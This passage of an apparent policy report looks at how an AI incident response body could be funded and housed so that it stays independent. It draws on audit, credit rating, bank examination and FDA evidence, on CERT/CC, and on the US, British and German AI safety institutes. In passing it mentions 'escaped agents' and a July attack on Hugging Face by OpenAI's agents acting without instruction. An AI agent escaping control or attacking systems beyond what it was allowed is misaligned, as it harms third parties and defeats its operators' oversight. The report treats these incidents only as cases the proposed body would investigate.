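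The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much central payment achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some of them would work alone. If plants still chose the auditor, they could shop for a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee. Higher pay without checks would give auditors no reason to report more accurately. The accuracy bonus probably had its own effect, since reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but that is a comparison over time, without random assignment. The experiment lasted only two years, and the economists warn that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The economists also raised the money in the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test a pool that polluters could lobby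 to shrink.

Gujarat's board went on to approve random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecking by academic auditors in 2012, and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. J-PAL adds that software now picks the auditor, without input from auditors or officials, and that plants pay a fixed cost. Polluters still provide the money, but they can't use it to reward a lenient auditor. If audits stay accurate, that would suggest that a body can safely take money from the firms it examines as long as they control neither the amount nor the choice of examiner. However, the measured gains come from the version in which auditors were paid from a central pool.

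India's national government has partly followed this approach. It issued environmental audit rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. TaxTMI explains that the rules call for random assignment of auditors, but Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025* notes that they leave fees and the payment process to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that independence will also require pooled payment, rotation of auditors and real penalties for misreporting.

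Assigning examiners by lottery and rechecking their results, as the Gujarat design did, would both be hard to copy for AI. A lottery needs many interchangeable examiners, and far fewer groups can investigate an escaped agent than can sample waste water. Inspectors can measure a factory's chimney again ten days later, but an AI agent may not repeat what it did. The nearest equivalent to a recheck would be a second team working separately from the same preserved logs, which is another reason to require developers to keep them.

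### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once sold their ratings to investors, but both later began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched first, and S&P followed four years later, in 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). Because of this gap, the researchers could compare S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

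While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. In the journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer. If S&P had just adopted a more generous method, ratings should have risen for all bonds.

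Of the four studies, this one comes closest to isolating who pays. It doesn't do so completely, because issuers that pay for ratings can also take their business elsewhere, so they gained the power to choose an agency when they began paying. The comparison also shows only that the agencies differed, and S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. Later work points the same way, though. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared one agency paid by issuers with another paid by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings of the same companies where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

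Changing who pays doesn't remove the bias if the new payer also wants a particular answer. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants rating companies favoured the position of the investor paying them. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny could expose a slanted rating. An AI incident body that relied on funding from insurers, or from companies that sell AI security products, might similarly overstate incidents.

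Ownership can have the same effect as fees. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) covers 2001 to 2010, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to the bonds of companies in which these shareholders had important investments, and the difference grew with the size and duration of the investment. An incident body that holds shares in developers, or whose founding donor does, could have a similar conflict of interest even if no developer pays it.

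### Banks that two supervisors examine in turn

American banks with state charters are supervised by both a state banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. State and federal examiners take turns at the same bank on a timetable set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) treats this timetable as almost an experiment, because a bank can't arrange for the more lenient examiner to come in a bad year. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules, so a persistent difference between their ratings must come from the examiners.

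In the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners offset some of this by upgrading more often. The leniency seems to have done harm, since the more lenient a bank's state examiners were relative to the federal ones, the more likely the bank was to get into severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues traced the difference in strictness to how much each supervisor cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at the banks.

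This last finding changed from the 2012 working paper, in which Agarwal and colleagues had named capture by the industry as a partial explanation for why some states were more lenient than others. Another weakness of the study is that two of its four authors then worked at Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the supervisors it compared. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent Agarwal and colleagues its comments in March of that year.

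State banking departments charge the banks they examine, while the two federal agencies do not bill state banks for examinations. The study can't isolate the effect of these fees, because the examiner's employer, budget and local ties also change when the turn passes from state to federal. It does show that the examiner's institution matters, and that a bank can get a lenient examiner without choosing or bribing one. By analogy, an incident body inside a department whose job is to promote American industry could go easy on developers out of sincere concern for jobs and exports, and changing the source of its money would not fix that.

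### Drug reviews and deadlines

Since 1992, companies applying to sell a new drug in the United States have paid a fee to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses the money to hire reviewers and in return commits to deadlines. In 2008 the target was to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. According to the same account, the schedule cut average review times from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, which got useful drugs to patients more than a year sooner. No law requires the FDA to meet the targets, but Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the targets with the industry before each renewal.

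Daniel Carpenter, who later co-edited the book on regulatory capture, reported with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines once the programme began. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later being given the FDA's most serious warning label. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

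FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the result did not hold after they corrected them. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data and defended the main finding. In a 2012 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter and three other co-authors again linked approvals just before the deadline with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Some of the link may come from the drugs themselves and not from rushed reviews, because a hard case might both take reviewers until the deadline and be more likely to go wrong later. The bunching of approvals before the deadline is well established, but the size of the safety effect is uncertain.

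The finding is about deadlines and doesn't prove that industry fees buy approvals. A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't hire a different regulator. The industry collectively obtained faster reviews by attaching a timetable to the money. An AI incident body could easily accept a similar bargain, such as a grant that requires a finding on each incident within 60 days. It would then probably issue many findings just before the deadline, some of them less thorough than they should have been. Tight deadlines suit the body's warnings to other companies better than its findings on causes, just as they suit a developer's first notice better than its full report.

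### The price of an unwelcome report

A small calculation shows how the same pressure would work on an incident body that lives on members' dues. Suppose that it costs $20 million a year and that its largest member, a developer, pays 45 per cent, or $9 million. If a report that embarrasses this developer carries a 20 per cent chance that it leaves, publishing has an expected cost of

0.20 × 0.45 × $20 million = $1.8 million.

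That counts only the first year of lost dues. If the developer would otherwise have stayed for three years and nobody replaces it, the expected loss is $5.4 million. The loss also grows with the number of reports. With four unwelcome reports in a year, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of making the developer leave, the probability that the developer leaves is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, and the expected loss in first-year dues is $5.3 million.

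The director could save money by grading the incident more mildly, without suppressing anything. If a grade one level lower cut the chance of the developer leaving from 20 to 5 per cent, it would be worth 0.15 × $9 million, or $1.35 million, enough to employ four analysts at $300,000 each. The director would have this incentive even if the developer threatened no one and didn't know the grade was in question.

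Spreading the dues among more members would help. If ten members each paid 10 per cent, losing one of them over the same report would cost the body $0.4 million. But there are so few frontier developers that the body would have to recruit cloud providers, banks and other users of AI, who have less reason to pay. Even then, a report that offended the whole industry could drive out several members at once.

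### Five ways to pay for the body

The designs below differ mainly in who could punish the body for a report and how long the punishment would take.

| Design | Who can cut the money | How fast | New dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary dues | Any member, acting alone | At the next renewal, or at once if it withholds payment | The largest members |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature, or the agency that approves the budget | Usually within a year | The supervising agency, and the industry as a lobby |
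| Pooled fund with blind allocation | Contributors to the pool, or its managers | At the next funding round | Whoever draws up the list of eligible investigators |
| Multi-year appropriation | The legislature; the executive, if it withholds the money | At expiry, or sooner if the legislature takes money back | The politicians who control renewal |
| Endowment | Nobody, once the gift is final; falling markets can shrink it | Over months or years | The trustees and the investments |

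AI industry bodies already run on voluntary dues, which companies can set up without waiting for a law. But in the calculation above, a single developer can do the most damage under this design.

A developer cannot withdraw its funding if the money comes from a compulsory levy, like those that American electricity and securities self-regulators collect. It might still supply 45 per cent of the budget, but it would have to persuade a legislature or an agency to cut that budget. If an unwelcome report gave it a 2 per cent chance of securing a cut of a quarter, or $5 million, the expected cost of publishing would be $0.1 million. The chance and the size of the cut are both guesses, and a developer with good political connections could have much better odds. The levy should also raise a fixed total that the payers divide among themselves. If it were a percentage of revenue, the body would lose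 money whenever a report drove away a developer's customers.

A pooled fund with blind allocation is the funding model closest to the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay into one fund, and a lottery would assign each incident to one of several qualified teams. This works only if the body contracts out its investigations, since a body that does them all itself has nothing to allocate. With few incidents and few teams, the assignments would also be easier to predict. If three teams were qualified and one had a contract with the developer under investigation, the lottery would choose between only two. The manager who decides which teams qualify would have more influence over the findings than the lottery, and so should have no stake in the results. The fund would still need a secure source of money, because contributors can leave a voluntary pool just as members can stop paying dues.

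A multi-year appropriation delays a legislature's chance to punish a body for a report by cutting its budget. With annual funding, the legislature can do this within months. Under a five-year grant, it would wait two and a half years on average for the next renewal, if reports came out evenly, and by then some of the angry legislators might have left or lost interest. The protection is weakest at the end of the term, when a director has the most reason to hold back a damaging report until the grant is renewed. Overlapping grants would reduce this problem, for example if half the budget came up for renewal at a time. A legislature can also take back money early, and a hostile executive can refuse to spend it, as several American public bodies found in 2025.

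An endowment of $500 million, drawn on at 4 per cent a year, would yield the full $20 million, and nobody would have to decide each year whether to fund the body. A donor would have great influence over the charter and the first trustees and, in principle, none after that. The money would be hard to raise because $500 million is 25 years of running costs in a single gift, and many of the people rich enough to give it have invested in AI. If the gift were in a developer's shares, or if the trustees bought an index fund full of technology companies, a damning report could reduce the body's income. The trustees would have to exclude developers from the portfolio and accept any loss of return.

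Rising costs are a slower problem. The body would compete for staff with the companies it investigates, whose salaries have climbed quickly. If its costs grew by 7 per cent a year and the fund earned 6 per cent, then after ten years the fund would hold about $543 million but the body would need $39 million a year, more than 7 per cent of the fund. It would then have to shrink or ask for money, probably from the companies and governments the endowment was meant to make it independent of. An endowed body also has nobody to stop it from becoming idle or careless, so its charter should provide for outside reviews of its work.

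A body that has to begin with voluntary dues can protect itself a little by holding a reserve. With $9 million, it could lose its largest member and keep all its staff for a year while it looked for other money. The reserve would not reduce the expected loss of $1.8 million, but the director could sign an unwelcome report without having to plan immediate layoffs.

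## The CERT/CC model of a university centre under government contract

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers and disabled perhaps a tenth of those then on the internet. Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it, but many sites had disconnected from the network for safety and missed the emailed instructions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon research office that had paid for the early internet, wanted a permanent contact point for future emergencies. It gave the job to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Defense Department research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and CERT/CC began work that month.

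DARPA could move quickly because the department already had a contract with the university, so it only had to add a task. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, recommends the same route for AI in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), noting that CERT had basic capabilities within several months.

### The contract

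The SEI is a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), one of about forty that universities, non-profits and companies run for American agencies. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, part of the government's purchasing rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, gives an FFRDC more access to government data and suppliers' proprietary data than an ordinary contractor has. In return, the centre must work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", avoid organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency.

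The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* requires the centre and its sponsor to agree on the centre's mission, what happens to its assets if the relationship ends, and whether it may work for anyone else. The agreement must also bar the centre from competing with ordinary companies for federal contracts. This makes it easier for a company to open its files to the SEI, which cannot use what it learns to outbid the company. But the ban doesn't have to cover the centre's parent, which might be the bigger worry for an AI body. Carnegie Mellon, the SEI's parent, has large AI laboratories that work with developers and also compete with them for researchers. A developer would probably want a written barrier between the incident team and the rest of the university.

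An agreement can last up to five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the centre, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the centre has stayed objective and independent. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), which rewrote the rules, keeps these tests. A sponsor that wants to leave must give the other agencies that use the centre a chance to take over, and if none does, the centre closes. The sponsor therefore judges the independence of a centre it pays for. That is reasonable if the pressure on the centre comes from industry, but a centre that had embarrassed its sponsor would have less reason to trust the review.

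Starting a new FFRDC takes longer than adding work to an existing one. Unless a law requires the centre, the agency must publish its plan to create it at least 90 days ahead. It must also verify that existing organisations can't meet the need. The Defense Department can't pay to run a centre that didn't exist before June 1986 until Congress has had a report on it for 60 days. The SEI predates June 1986, so this last rule doesn't apply to it.

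### Who pays

DARPA first funded CERT/CC, and *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) still described it as funded by the Defense Department. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security joined with Carnegie Mellon to create US-CERT, the federal government's response team, and began funding CERT/CC too. The change was gradual, and *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges Defense Department funding. By October 2023, according to NAIAC, CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, was supporting CERT's work in collaboration with the Defense Department, which remained the SEI's sponsor. Homeland Security therefore helps pay for CERT's work, while the Defense Department holds the contract that keeps its host, the SEI, in existence.

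That contract is less secure than it looks. In June 2025 the Defense Department renewed it for five years from 1 July, with a ceiling of $1.5 billion, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The Air Force, which awarded the contract, describes a ten-year renewal, according to Collins in *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, perhaps because it counts an optional second term, which the 2015 contract also had. The ceiling only limits what agencies may order. ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D* reports that $416,000 was committed at signing. The SEI's revenue from grants and contracts in fiscal 2024 was $148.8 million, about half the yearly average that the new ceiling would allow.

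In October 2025, less than four months into the new term, the university laid off 75 SEI employees, a tenth of the institute's workforce. Its vice president for research blamed the SEI's financial structure as an FFRDC and shifting federal priorities, according to Higher Ed Dive. A spokeswoman quoted in Stepler's *CMU cuts 75 employees in its Software Engineering Institute* would not discuss the effect on operations, so it is unclear whether CERT/CC lost anyone. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA, CERT/CC's other payer, extended the contract for CVE, the catalogue that gives each software flaw a reference number, only hours before it would have lapsed. There is no sign that anyone cut the SEI's money because of something it published. Still, a director who has just lost a tenth of the staff will be more wary of offending a sponsor.

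The SEI's sponsor also makes it an awkward host for AI incident reports. When the Defense Department extended the SEI's contract in 2020, Carnegie Mellon University named the sponsor as the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who designed the new reporting process, now holds that post. If he chose the SEI to receive reports, and his office is still its sponsor, one official would shape the mandate, oversee the host and advise on whether to renew its contract.

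Some of the SEI's income comes from companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth* says the institute's annual funding more than tripled under its departing director, through work for the Defense Department, other agencies and industry. The SEI would have to disclose whether any frontier developer was a customer before hosting an AI incident body.

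### A report's route through the centre

A researcher who finds a software flaw can report it through a form on CERT/CC's website. Staff check the claim and decide whether to take the case. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because they lack time. If they take the case, they contact the company that makes the product and give it the researcher's name unless the researcher objects. They also set a publication date, typically 45 days after they first try to reach the company.

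The vendor can use the time before publication to write and test a patch, while CERT/CC helps warn other companies that have built the product into their own products. If the vendor never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway. A week or two before publication, staff send a draft to the vendor and the researcher for comments. The published notice can include a statement from the vendor, even one that disputes the finding.

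CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows the publication date to move earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix is hard, for example because it requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC makes the final decision about what appears on its own site, but the researcher remains free to publish at any time.

No step in this procedure gives the payer a vote on the publication date. Because there is a default date, a sponsor that wanted a delay would have to ask for one, and the researcher could publish regardless. The payer does have some less direct influence:

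- Sponsors are among those who may see a report before publication, along with vendors, outside experts and critical infrastructure sites at risk. A defence agency could therefore learn of an unfixed flaw weeks before the public does, and might prefer to use it.
- CERT/CC sends reports about flaws in US government websites to CISA, so one of its payers handles the complaints about government systems.
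- CERT/CC can decline to publish a case, and outsiders won't know unless the researcher tells them.
- The budget limits how many cases staff can take.

The SEI also reviews some of what its staff write. One copy of the disclosure guide by Householder and colleagues still has template text that directs staff to a Release Review Office if they are unsure whether their work needs review before release. The text doesn't show whether the sponsor takes part or whether the office has ever stopped a security notice. An AI body's charter should name the reviewer and limit the review to specific grounds, such as classified information.

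### Three tests of neutrality

The Software Engineering Institute's *Work with Us* claims that the institute's research is objective and independent and that it does business free from conflict of interest. CERT/CC's history gives some reason to qualify these claims.

During the 1990s CERT/CC usually waited for a vendor to produce a fix before it published a flaw. Many security researchers thought this let vendors take as long as they liked, and Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993 partly so that people could publish flaws in full. Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws* quotes Russ Cooper, who ran a similar list, as saying people believed that "CERT knew of things but never told anyone other than the vendor".

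The government funded CERT/CC, so vendors' money can't explain why it favoured them. CERT/CC depended on vendors to write the fixes, and its staff thought publishing a flaw without a fix would mostly help attackers. An AI incident body that relies on developers for logs and explanations could come to favour them in the same way, even if it takes no money from them.

CERT/CC answered the complaint with a 45-day rule. From 9 October 2000, it promised to publish flaws after 45 days whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Elias Levy of the security company SecurityFocus, which published flaws immediately, called this a step in the right direction. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that attackers "don't need 45 days". The rule didn't settle how much delay is best for the public, but it let outsiders see when CERT/CC was late and ask why. A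 payer can also reduce what the public learns by keeping the budget small. Corey Cohen, a member of CERT/CC's technical staff, admitted that limits on staff and money had made it less likely to cover flaws in products that were not widely used.

The Internet Security Alliance created a more direct conflict of interest. The SEI and the Electronic Industries Alliance, a trade association, launched it in April 2001 as a membership group for companies. Members paid yearly dues and received CERT/CC's warnings before the public did. They could protect their systems sooner, and the dues would supplement federal money. But the sooner CERT/CC published, the less the membership was worth. If CERT/CC told members about a flaw on day 5 and the public on day 45, members had a 40-day head start. Publishing on day 15 would have cut it to 10 days. No public evidence shows that CERT/CC ever held back a notice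 for this reason. Even so, an incident body shouldn't have income that falls when it publishes sooner, and small firms that couldn't afford the dues were running the same flawed software. CERT/CC's current policy gives early access to trusted parties who can help with the solution, which is a better criterion than payment.

In 2014 SEI researchers tested a way of identifying users of Tor, a network that hides people's locations. They ran the test on the live network without the advance coordination that CERT/CC normally offers a vendor. Carnegie Mellon's lawyers stopped a planned conference talk because the SEI had not approved the material for release. The FBI then obtained the results by subpoena and used them against Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market. A federal judge later confirmed that the Defense Department had funded the research. The FBI denied paying the university for it, and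 Carnegie Mellon said it complies with lawful subpoenas and receives no money for doing so. A prosecutor could likewise subpoena developers' confidential reports from a university that holds them. The university's contract with a sponsor can't override a subpoena, so protection would have to come from a statute or from destroying the identifying details, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

### The AI Security Incident Response Team

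Carnegie Mellon's SEI already has an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which partly opened in August 2023 and was fully operational that October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Carnegie Mellon's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes the team's remit as analysing and responding to threats and security incidents arising from AI in any sector, above all in critical infrastructure and defence. Infosecurity Magazine found that in practice the team concentrated on vulnerabilities in AI systems used by defence and national security organisations. Its work included ordinary software flaws, weaknesses that let an attacker fool a model with crafted inputs, and attacks that combine the two.

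Its public output is mostly about procedure and flaws. It includes a 2024 security conference presentation on lessons from the team's first six months, a paper on coordinating the disclosure of AI flaws, and the Software Engineering Institute's podcast *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024). One of the team's lessons was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. That is true of a flaw that lets an outsider steal a model or take it over. But in the July attack on Hugging Face, nobody had taken over OpenAI's agents, so patching software would not have explained why they attacked. Greg Touhill, who directs the SEI's CERT division, said in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* that working out whether an AI system is under attack or has a defect takes "the acme of skill". In a control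 incident, there is a third possibility, that the system is running normally and doing something its operator never asked for.

In July 2026 the SEI gained a new source of reports in FLARE-AI, a website it helped to develop, where anyone can describe an AI flaw or incident in a standard format and send it to the SEI, government agencies, incident databases or developers. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports to the SEI enter CERT/CC's case system, where staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, says that a reporter usually looks at one model, but her colleagues can check whether other vendors' products have the same weakness.

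The CERT/CC model suits flaws that outsiders discover. CERT/CC has leverage because it already holds the researcher's report and can tell the vendor that it will publish in 45 days. But the developer is often the first to know about a control incident. CERT/CC then has nothing to publish until the developer reports it, and a publication deadline gives the developer no reason to report. CERT/CC would have leverage if the agent reached someone else's system and the victim reported the incident, as Hugging Face could have done. For other incidents, a university centre would need either a legal duty on developers to report or a reporting channel that they trust.

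### The advisory committee's proposal

In October 2023, NAIAC proposed that the Commerce Department lead a group of agencies in sponsoring an "AI Lead Rapid Response Team" at one or more existing FFRDCs. The team would catalogue incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and recommend fixes for companies, civilian agencies and the military. It would handle open, restricted and classified work together. The committee argued that an FFRDC could do a government job and also give companies a trusted place to share proprietary information, and that existing budgets could cover much of the cost.

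Shared sponsorship would help if one agency lost interest, because the others could keep the team going. It wouldn't protect the team from a president, who directs all the agencies the committee had in mind. The proposed remit is also broad, ranging from deepfake videos and the criminal use of AI to its effects on financial stability. A small team could easily spend its time on the most visible problems and neglect escaped agents. The proposal also has no rule on when the team must publish or what a sponsor may see or delay, although CERT/CC had needed such a rule to answer its critics.

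Ramayya Krishnan, a member of the committee, was a dean at Carnegie Mellon, whose SEI was an obvious candidate for the work. His expertise made him a natural adviser, but an agency weighing the recommendation should know about the connection. In November 2023 the Commerce Department chose a different model and announced the AI Safety Institute, the first version of the testing centre that NIST runs today.

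### Pay, secrets and speed

A university would struggle to match what developers pay. The SEI's 2024 revenue was about $220,000 for each of the 675 people it employed in mid-2025, and that has to cover benefits, offices and equipment as well as salaries. Frontier developers have advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, before any shares. But an incident body doesn't need hundreds of such people. Twenty investigators at a full cost of $600,000 each would take $12 million a year, about 8 per cent of the SEI's revenue. It might be harder to pay them so much more than their colleagues when the institute recently laid off a tenth of its staff and the university paused merit raises in 2025. Some people would accept less for the freedom to publish and teach, provided the sponsor actually let them publish.

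Holding classified material would be easier at the SEI, which works for the Defense Department and already has cleared staff. But the agency that classified the information decides when to release it, so a sponsor that cannot delay an ordinary notice could still delay one that contains a classified detail. Also, many AI researchers at American universities are foreign citizens, who generally can't get clearances. It would be sensible to keep the main team and its reports unclassified and have a few cleared people receive government warnings, so that classified information in one case doesn't restrict work on others.

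CERT/CC's current procedure is too slow for an AI agent that is still running. If CERT/CC had learned of the attack on Hugging Face on its first day and started a 45-day countdown to publication, the countdown would have ended on 25 August, six weeks after the attack ended. The policy allows faster publication during active exploitation, but the published steps contain no commitment to respond within hours. The slowness comes from the procedure's design, since in the 1990s CERT/CC ran a telephone hotline with staff on call outside office hours. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five employees, allowing for leave and training. Keeping two on duty would take ten employees and cost about $2.2 million a year, based on the SEI's average revenue per employee. An AI incident response body would also need a named contact at each developer who answers at night and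 has permission to talk before the lawyers have met.

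## Government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Germany

Governments already employ people who could do much of an incident response body's work. Staff at the institutes that test advanced AI models know the developers' engineers, handle secret material and can warn other agencies within minutes, which a university centre under contract would struggle to match. A minister could give the institutes this work without waiting for a new law, but could also redirect it or take it away just as easily.

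The table compares two working institutes, CAISSI and UK AISI, with DE-AISI, the institute that Germany is setting up.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | DE-AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Departmental decision; no statute of its own | Departmental decision; no statute | Decision of the National Security Council; legal form still open |
| Parent department | Commerce, through NIST | Science, Innovation and Technology | Undecided; it starts inside two existing agencies |
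| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million | Not announced; proposals start at €60 million |
| Who can dismiss the head | The Commerce Department | The department, under civil service employment rules | Undecided; the government, if it chooses a state-owned company |
| Who controls publication | Formally the Commerce Department; the White House's part is unclear | In practice the institute, though the department could overrule it | Undecided |

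*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, gives the American budget figure and puts it at about an eighth of the British one. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the British figure as £66 million, which roughly fits that ratio.

### CAISSI under three names

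The Commerce Department founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden's executive order on AI. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute survived, and that June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that the centre's revised mission put more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

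Lutnick's announcement also gave the centre the job of guarding American companies against burdensome regulation abroad, which conflicts with incident work. The EU's AI Office might use a published account of an escaped agent at an American developer as evidence in a case against that developer, so the centre's mission would give its staff a reason to publish less about the incident.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities, but the AP reports that it hired him and fired him within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that he was asked to resign. The reason he lost the post is less certain,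 but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* relays reports that his past work at Anthropic counted against him because the company was then in a dispute with the administration.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports that a Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Reuters without giving a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held the role in November. Also in July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the programme for sharing information about software flaws, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not as its central body.

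The second renaming followed Trump's decision in September to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). NIST had given its general AI page the new label by 30 September (NIST, *Super intelligence*, 2017), and Reuters was using the centre's present name by 12 October.

Also on 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In the version of the story carried by CNA, a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.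 A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department, so at that stage the report depended on The Information's sources.

The AP's investigation of 8 November supports part of it. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The AP also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that, since August, members of Congress had been asking why. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, but in a statement it pointed to the SI Force and to a report on risks that Trump has commissioned from his council of science advisers.

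The new reporting line can't have caused the silence, because Congress noticed it two months before the reported move. The co-management arrangement and the staff departures that the AP mentions both came early enough to have contributed, but there is no public evidence that anyone ordered the centre to stop. NIST still publishes guidance, such as October's voluntary practices on control incidents, which include developers sending their reports to this same centre.

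Before it went quiet, the centre published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV. Under its first name it had also published tests of American models, which it ran with the British institute in late 2024. The assessments of Chinese models are weak evidence of whether its parent department would let it publish embarrassing findings about an American model, because a department that promotes American industry loses nothing by exposing weaknesses in a foreign competitor's product. The emphasis on Chinese models could have an innocent explanation, since anyone can download them, whereas American developers share unreleased models under confidentiality agreements.

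The informal reporting line may matter more than a formal transfer would to a developer deciding whether to report an escaped agent, because the developer can't tell who will read the report. The SI Force, whose leaders include the FTC's chairman, answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Nobody has put the chain of command in writing, so it is also hard to establish later who asked for a delay in publishing.

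### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Parliament has never passed an Act giving it duties or powers. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit, and added a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, none of which needed a vote in Parliament. The same announcement included a partnership between the government and Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the department was seeking to work with a company whose models its own institute tests.

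The institute has nonetheless published steadily. According to an opinion article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The article was written by a policy fellow sponsored by Google, which is also one of the companies the institute tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. CEPA also quotes a recent assessment by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, that calls this "world-leading work".

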